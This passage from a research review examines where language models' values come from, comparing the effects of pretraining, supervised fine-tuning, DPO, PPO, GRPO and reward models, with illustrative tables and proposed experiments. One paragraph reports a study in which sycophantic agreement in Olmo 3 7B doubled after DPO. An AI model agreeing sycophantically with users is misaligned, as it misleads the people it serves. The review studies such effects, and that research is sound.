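This is strong evidence that something from pretraining survives preference training, because its effect can be compared directly with that of the later seed. But all five T5 copies had the same architecture and training text, so the differences between their reward models by base model didn't come from developers' choices. A gap between one Llama and one Gemma could therefore also be partly an accident of two particular pretraining runs. The earlier log probability results make this less likely for "freedom" and "love",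 since that contrast appeared across model sizes, but that comparison didn't cover the reward models trained here.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, also varied the data. They trained two language models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three seeds for every combination. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the tendency to judge a treatment differently depending on whether a question mentions its survival rate or its death rate. Models with the same pretrained base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data, and the seed had a smaller effect.

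Those were language models that generate answers, so the result may not hold for reward models, but the same design can be applied to them. Christian and colleagues already have two base models and two datasets. Training each combination with three seeds, on the same number of pairs, would require 12 reward models and let them compare the effects of the base model, the data and chance on the same scale.

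### When a gap counts as closed

Repeated runs would also allow a proper test of whether the gap closes. A non-significant t-test on the final models would not show that the gap is gone, because data from few or noisy runs may be as compatible with a large gap as with no gap. With two runs per base model, almost any gap would be non-significant.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter. The test then asks whether the data rule out gaps beyond the margin in either direction. In practice, this means calculating a 90% confidence interval and checking that all of it lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. (The interval is 90% because the method consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level.)

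The invented results below compare five Gemma-based reward models with five Llama-based ones. The gap is the number of places by which communion ranks above agency in the Gemma-based models, minus the corresponding number for the Llama-based models. The margin is five places.

| Gap | Standard error | p-value for a difference | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | .15 | −0.7 to 8.7 | undecided |
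| 1 | 1.0 | .35 | −0.9 to 2.9 | closed |
| 3 | 0.8 | .006 | 1.5 to 4.5 | closed, though a small difference remains |
| 12 | 2.5 | .001 | 7.3 to 16.7 | persists |

The first two results are non-significant, but only the second shows that the gap has closed. The third is highly significant but too small to matter. A claim that a gap persists should likewise require the whole interval to lie beyond the margin, as in the last row.

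Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results, or they can choose one that gives the answer they want. A fixed number of places is hard to justify, because a shift of five places matters much more at the top of a list than in the middle. A better way would be to train the same language model with each reward model, find out how large a gap has to be before the resulting chatbots' answers differ noticeably, and set the margin there.

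The number of runs needed depends on how much results vary between seeds. If there is no real gap and the standard deviation between seeds is half the margin, five or six reward models per base model give roughly an 80% chance of showing equivalence. If the standard deviation is as large as the margin, about 18 are needed. Even 18 is feasible for models with 2 or 3 billion parameters trained with LoRA, and researchers could tell from the first few runs which case applies.

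## Following values through the other stages of post-training

A reward model's leaning affects users only if training passes it on to the language model they talk to. Other training can also change that model's values. Post-training, which follows pretraining, usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which produces an instruction-tuned model. Preference training comes next, and it either uses a reward model or trains directly on preference pairs. To find out which stage gave a model its values, researchers ask the same questions of checkpoints from before and after each stage.

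### Measuring drift in a model's answers

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, use 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" A model answers each question five times, and GPT-4o estimates the probabilities that each answer supports, opposes or is neutral towards the topic. Averaging these probabilities over a topic's 50 questions gives three numbers that add up to 1. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

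The drift magnitude for a stance is the change in its average probability v between the start and end of a training stage:

drift magnitude = v(end) − v(start)

The drift time is the share of training that passes before the stance gets close to its highest or lowest value:

drift time = steps until v is within the 95% confidence interval of its extreme / total steps

When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the model's probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38. The drift time was 0.09, which means that nearly all of the change happened in the first tenth of training.

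Drift magnitude compares only the start and end of a run, so it misses a stance that rises and then falls back. Drift time means little when a stance hardly moves. In one of the runs below, opposition to immigration has a drift magnitude of 0.00, so its drift time of 0.42 probably reflects noise.

### Fine-tuning sets the stance, and common preference data change it less

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned each of four pretrained models (two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3) on WildChat or on Alpaca, a synthetic set of tasks and answers. On immigration, WildChat made the models more neutral and Alpaca made them more supportive. These shifts match the stances most common in each dataset. Among answers on the study's topics, 72.3% are neutral in WildChat and 67% are supportive in Alpaca, although both datasets are meant to teach models to follow instructions.

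The researchers then trained the fine-tuned models on preference pairs in three ways. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. DPO, described earlier, uses only the pairs and a reference model. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) uses only the pairs, and trains the model until the preferred answer is more probable than the rejected one by a set margin. The table shows the drift magnitudes for training on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset.

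| Topic | Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | support | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| | neutral | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| | oppose | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | support | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| | neutral | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| | oppose | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Climate change | support | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| | neutral | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| | oppose | −0.01 | 0.10 | −0.03 |

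Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal. That description fits abortion better than climate change, where PPO raised support by 0.20 and SimPO by 0.27. They count a smaller increase, the 0.15 rise in support for immigration after fine-tuning Llama 3 3B on Alpaca, as evidence that SFT matters. Every method also made the model less neutral on every topic.

The researchers attribute the limited drift to the preference data, in which the two answers in a typical pair differ in style and length but take much the same stance. To test this, they generated pairs for 9,453 prompts in which one answer supports a position and the other opposes it. When the supporting answers were labelled as preferred, DPO raised Llama 3 3B's support on immigration by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO left it unchanged. So preference training can change values a great deal when the paired answers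 express opposing values, but the size of the change depends on the method.

### Varying the opinion mixture and the order of training

Bhatia and colleagues always ran preference training after SFT. A stage's result depends on both the training in that stage and the model it starts from, and we can't separate these effects by testing only one order. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* addresses this by varying the order of the stages and the opinions in the data.

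The study uses survey questions on which two groups of Americans give different majority answers. There are 200 such questions for political party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. For each attribute, the researchers made 11 training sets, in which the share of answers from one group runs from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They trained pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B (an open model from the Allen Institute for AI) in five ways:

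- SFT alone
- SFT, then DPO
- SFT, then GRPO
- SFT, then DPO, then GRPO
- SFT, then GRPO, then DPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. Here, a fixed rule sets the reward by checking for the target option, so there is no reward model.

The agreement score measures which group a model sides with:

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

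Here n₁ and n₂ count the questions on which the model gives the majority answer of group 1 and group 2, respectively. If a model matches Democrats on 60 questions, Republicans on 30 and neither on 10, its Democratic agreement score is 60/90, or 0.67. A score of 0.5 means the model matches both groups equally often.

In one set of runs, every stage before the last used a balanced mixture, so the last stage usually started from a score near 0.5. The researchers measured amplification, the number of points by which the agreement score exceeds the majority group's share of the data. The figures below show amplification for political party, on questions that the training data cover in different wording. Each figure is an average over eight mixtures, with a maximum possible value of 25 points.

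| Last stage | Stages before it | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | SFT | 17.9 | 17.3 | 16.1 |
| DPO | SFT, GRPO | 17.3 | 17.6 | 8.1 |
| GRPO | SFT | 11.4 | 1.9 | 13.1 |
| GRPO | SFT, DPO | 0.2 | 6.1 | 4.0 |

In Llama, GRPO amplifies opinions by 11.4 points when it comes straight after SFT, but hardly at all when it follows DPO. The researchers suggest that DPO makes the model so sure of its answers that all the samples GRPO compares are the same, which leaves GRPO little to learn from. In both Llama and Qwen, DPO has nearly the same effect whether it comes before or after GRPO, so that effect probably comes from DPO itself.

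### Why balanced data can leave a preference in place

The researchers also tested whether further training can remove a preference. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each of the 11 party mixtures, which gave starting models with Democratic agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99, and then varied the mixture in the last stage. Changing the last mixture while keeping the same starting model shows the effect of that stage. Any differences that remain between starting models after training on the same last mixture show how much of the earlier preference survives.

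A second round of SFT removed almost all of the models' earlier partisan lean. All 11 models reached a neutral score of 0.5 at some training mixture between 40% and 60% Democratic. Balanced DPO changed the models' scores little, and the most partisan models became neutral only when a clear majority of the answers opposed their lean.

The two loss functions explain much of this difference. Suppose that a share p of the labels for a question favour the Democratic answer, and let b be the logarithm of the odds that the starting model gives this answer rather than the Republican one. SFT's loss is lowest when the model gives the Democratic answer with probability p, whatever b was. DPO's loss is lowest when the difference in implicit reward between the two answers is log(p/(1 − p)), and the implicit reward measures change from the starting model. The ideal results are therefore

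log odds after SFT = log(p/(1 − p))

log odds after DPO = b + β·log(p/(1 − p))

where β has the same meaning as in the earlier formula for implicit reward. With balanced labels the logarithm is zero, so SFT moves the model to even odds and DPO leaves it at b. The next table shows this for an invented model that starts with a 2% probability of the Democratic answer, with β at 10.

| Democratic share of labels | Probability after SFT | Probability after DPO |
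|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 2% |
| 60% | 60% | 54% |
| 70% | 70% | 99% |

Real training stops short of these ideal values, but they show that a modest majority of opposing labels can completely reverse a preference, so DPO's failure to remove one with balanced data doesn't mean the method is weak.

Combining DPO and GRPO made preferences harder to remove. When models went through SFT, DPO and then GRPO, no final mixture could bring 4 of the 11 Llama models, 5 of the Qwen models and 8 of the OLMo models to equal agreement. This may be partly because the DPO stage used the same partisan mixture as SFT, which reinforced the preference again.

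Two-stage models can also have a neutral agreement score while the first stage still affects their behaviour. When told to ignore the question and choose the other group's answer, models that had been neutral after both stages switched answers on 58% of the questions where they could. Models that had started out partisan and become neutral switched on only 5% to 7%.

### Olmo's values at each stage

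These experiments use training data built or chosen for research. The Allen Institute for AI releases Olmo 3's intermediate checkpoints, so researchers can also test a complete recipe for training a chatbot. The LessWrong post *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* compares five checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Instruct, taken after pretraining, SFT for reasoning, SFT for following instructions, DPO, and reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

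At each checkpoint, the model answered 43,960 queries, each of which set two of 265 values against each other. A language model rated how strongly each answer favoured each of the two values, on a scale from 0 to 6. The value with the higher rating won the comparison, and a Bradley–Terry model turned the wins into a score for every value.

The rankings changed most during instruction SFT and DPO, less during reasoning SFT and least during reinforcement learning. Values related to safety, such as "trauma responsiveness", rose during SFT and fell again during DPO. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a workshop paper on this work by Sun, Conmy and Engels, predicted the DPO changes from the preference data without training a model. The predictions were based on how far the difference in hidden states between preferred and rejected answers points in the direction of each value. The correlation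 between predicted and actual changes was 0.74, but most of the change came from Olmo refusing fewer requests, so a single habit can greatly shift a ranking of 265 values.

Other work on Olmo models also finds large effects of DPO. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophantic agreement in Olmo 3 7B more than doubled after DPO and persisted through reinforcement learning. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026), a bias towards harmless options in the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model stayed flat through SFT, then jumped at DPO. It didn't appear in the reasoning version, which went through the same stages with different preference data. The Instruct preference pairs rank chat replies, while the reasoning pairs contrast a strong model's responses with a weak model's on reasoning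 tasks.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) is closer to Bhatia and colleagues' conclusion. It fits a model of risky choice to Olmo 3 7B and finds that the Instruct and reasoning versions already differ after SFT. It finds no systematic change from DPO or reinforcement learning.

These results are compatible if different stages can change different values, depending on which values their training data contrast. UltraFeedback's pairs seldom differ on abortion, so training on them with DPO should do little to change a model's stance on it, whereas pairs of chat replies can differ consistently in how agreeable or cautious they are. The Olmo results don't test the influence of a reward model, however, because DPO doesn't use a separate one and the last stage relies on checkable answers.

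### Base-model differences that outlast the same training

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares base models directly, using questions about polite speech. Someone has baked a cake, and a speaker privately rates it from one to five stars. The language model then chooses what the speaker will say from eight options (four descriptions and their negations).

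The researchers fit these choices with a formula that psychologists developed for people. The probability of a remark is proportional to e^(α·U), where

U = ω_inf·(information) + ω_soc·(kindness) + ω_pre·(self-presentation)

Information is how well the listener can infer the true rating from the remark, kindness is how good the remark should make the listener feel, and self-presentation is how well it conveys the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. That balance is a separate number, φ, which runs from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all information). The constant α sets how reliably the speaker picks the best remark.

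Murthy and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback or on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with DPO or PPO. Each of the eight combinations had one pass of SFT on the preferred answers and one pass of preference training. The models' value weights changed most in the first quarter of preference training. UltraFeedback led to more weight on information and Anthropic's data to more weight on kindness, but the two base models did not converge on the same weights. Qwen gave more weight to information and less to self-presentation than Llama with every combination of dataset and training method.

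The researchers attribute this to "the choice of base model and pretraining data". Their experiment supports the choice of base model as the cause, but not pretraining data specifically, because both models had already gone through their developers' instruction tuning, which could have caused the difference. The experiment does show that a shared round of SFT doesn't erase every difference between base models, at least when the round is short and its data don't specifically teach how to comment on a friend's cake.

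### How much comes from pretraining

Pretraining and instruction tuning evidently both contribute to the gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models, but the results here don't show how much each contributes. If SFT can reset a model's values, most of the gap might come from Meta's and Google's instruction tuning. In support of a role for instruction tuning, Malik and colleagues found different preferences in reward models built on Tulu and Llama, even though the two share a pretrained model. However, the pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma already differ in the same direction as the reward models, and Itzhak and colleagues found that cognitive biases follow the pretrained model more than the instruction data.

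The SFT experiments don't settle the matter either. The agreement study couldn't score its models before SFT, because the pretrained models chose the first option listed for at least 94.9% of the questions, regardless of content. The removal experiment therefore began with preferences that an earlier round of SFT had created. A leaning learned from trillions of words of pretraining text may be harder to remove than one learned from a few thousand survey answers.

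The removal test also used questions that the training data covered with different wording. The models' answers shifted less with the opinion mixture on questions that the training data didn't cover. Few instruction datasets contain much about whether freedom or love is the greatest thing, so SFT might not change leanings like this.

A change in a model's answers doesn't show that the corresponding information is gone from its body either, and a reward model inherits that body. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) studies whether OLMo 2 32B's choices follow the positive or negative valence of its internal state. This behaviour grew markedly during DPO, but the internal directions that represent positive and negative had hardly changed since pretraining. Preference training seems to have used a distinction that was already there. Reward model training could do the same with a value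 that SFT had removed from the model's answers.

Instruction tuning can also transfer another model's values. In the agreement study, partisan versions of Llama answered questions from tests of mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, and the researchers fine-tuned smaller models on those answers. Each smaller model moved towards the political or religious side of the Llama version that had produced its training data, although that data contained no opinion questions. When developers fine-tune one model on another's answers, part of the apparent effect of instruction tuning may come from the other model's pretraining.

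To measure how much pretraining and instruction tuning each contribute, researchers could tune pretrained Llama and Gemma separately on each of two instruction datasets, one rich in agency and one in communion, and then train a reward model from each of the four resulting models on the same preference pairs. Differences between reward models with the same instruction data would show the effect of the pretrained model, and differences between those with the same pretrained model would show the effect of instruction tuning.

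### From a reward model's leaning to a chatbot's answers

Christian and colleagues measured reward models and did not train a language model with them. They infer an effect on chatbots from the words at the top of the rankings. If b is the language model's log odds of one answer over another before training, and Δr is the difference between the answers' reward scores, the idealised formula from the first section becomes

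log odds after training = b + β·Δr

Suppose a language model recommends the job in the distant city 40% of the time and staying near family 60% of the time. With β at 1, a reward model that scores the career answer 0.8 points higher would raise that answer's share to 60%, while a 0.3-point difference would raise it to 47%. The two models' leanings add up, so a developer who builds both from Llama may be counting Llama's leaning twice.

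Training can change a model's values much less than the formula predicts. In Bhatia and colleagues' test with contrasting pairs, PPO changed support for immigration by 0.00 when the labels favoured supporting answers and by −0.02 when they favoured opposing ones. The researchers attribute this to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and they saw larger drifts with a weaker penalty. Alternatively, the reward model may have learned to tell the synthetic answers apart but given similar scores to the language model's own answers. Comparing its scores for the language model's supporting and opposing answers would show which explanation is right.

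Murthy and colleagues' results suggest a stronger influence. All their PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, and φ ended at about 0.7 for both base models and both datasets. With DPO, Qwen's φ went almost to 1 while Llama's stayed more balanced. This pattern would arise if a shared reward model pulled different language models towards the same balance. But the other weights did not converge under PPO, and the study used only one reward model, so it can't show whether a reward model built on a different base would have pulled them towards a different balance.

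No published experiment seems to have trained the same language model with reward models that differ only in their base and then measured its values. Malik and colleagues came close when they trained a Tulu model with Tulu-based and Llama-based reward models, but they measured its skills rather than its values. Researchers could run this test by training copies of one language model with the reward models that Christian and colleagues trained on Llama and Gemma with identical data. They could then ask each copy Bhatia and colleagues' questions, along with some that set career against family, and compare the drift magnitudes. They would need to repeat this at several penalty strengths, because under a strong enough penalty no reward model would make a visible difference.
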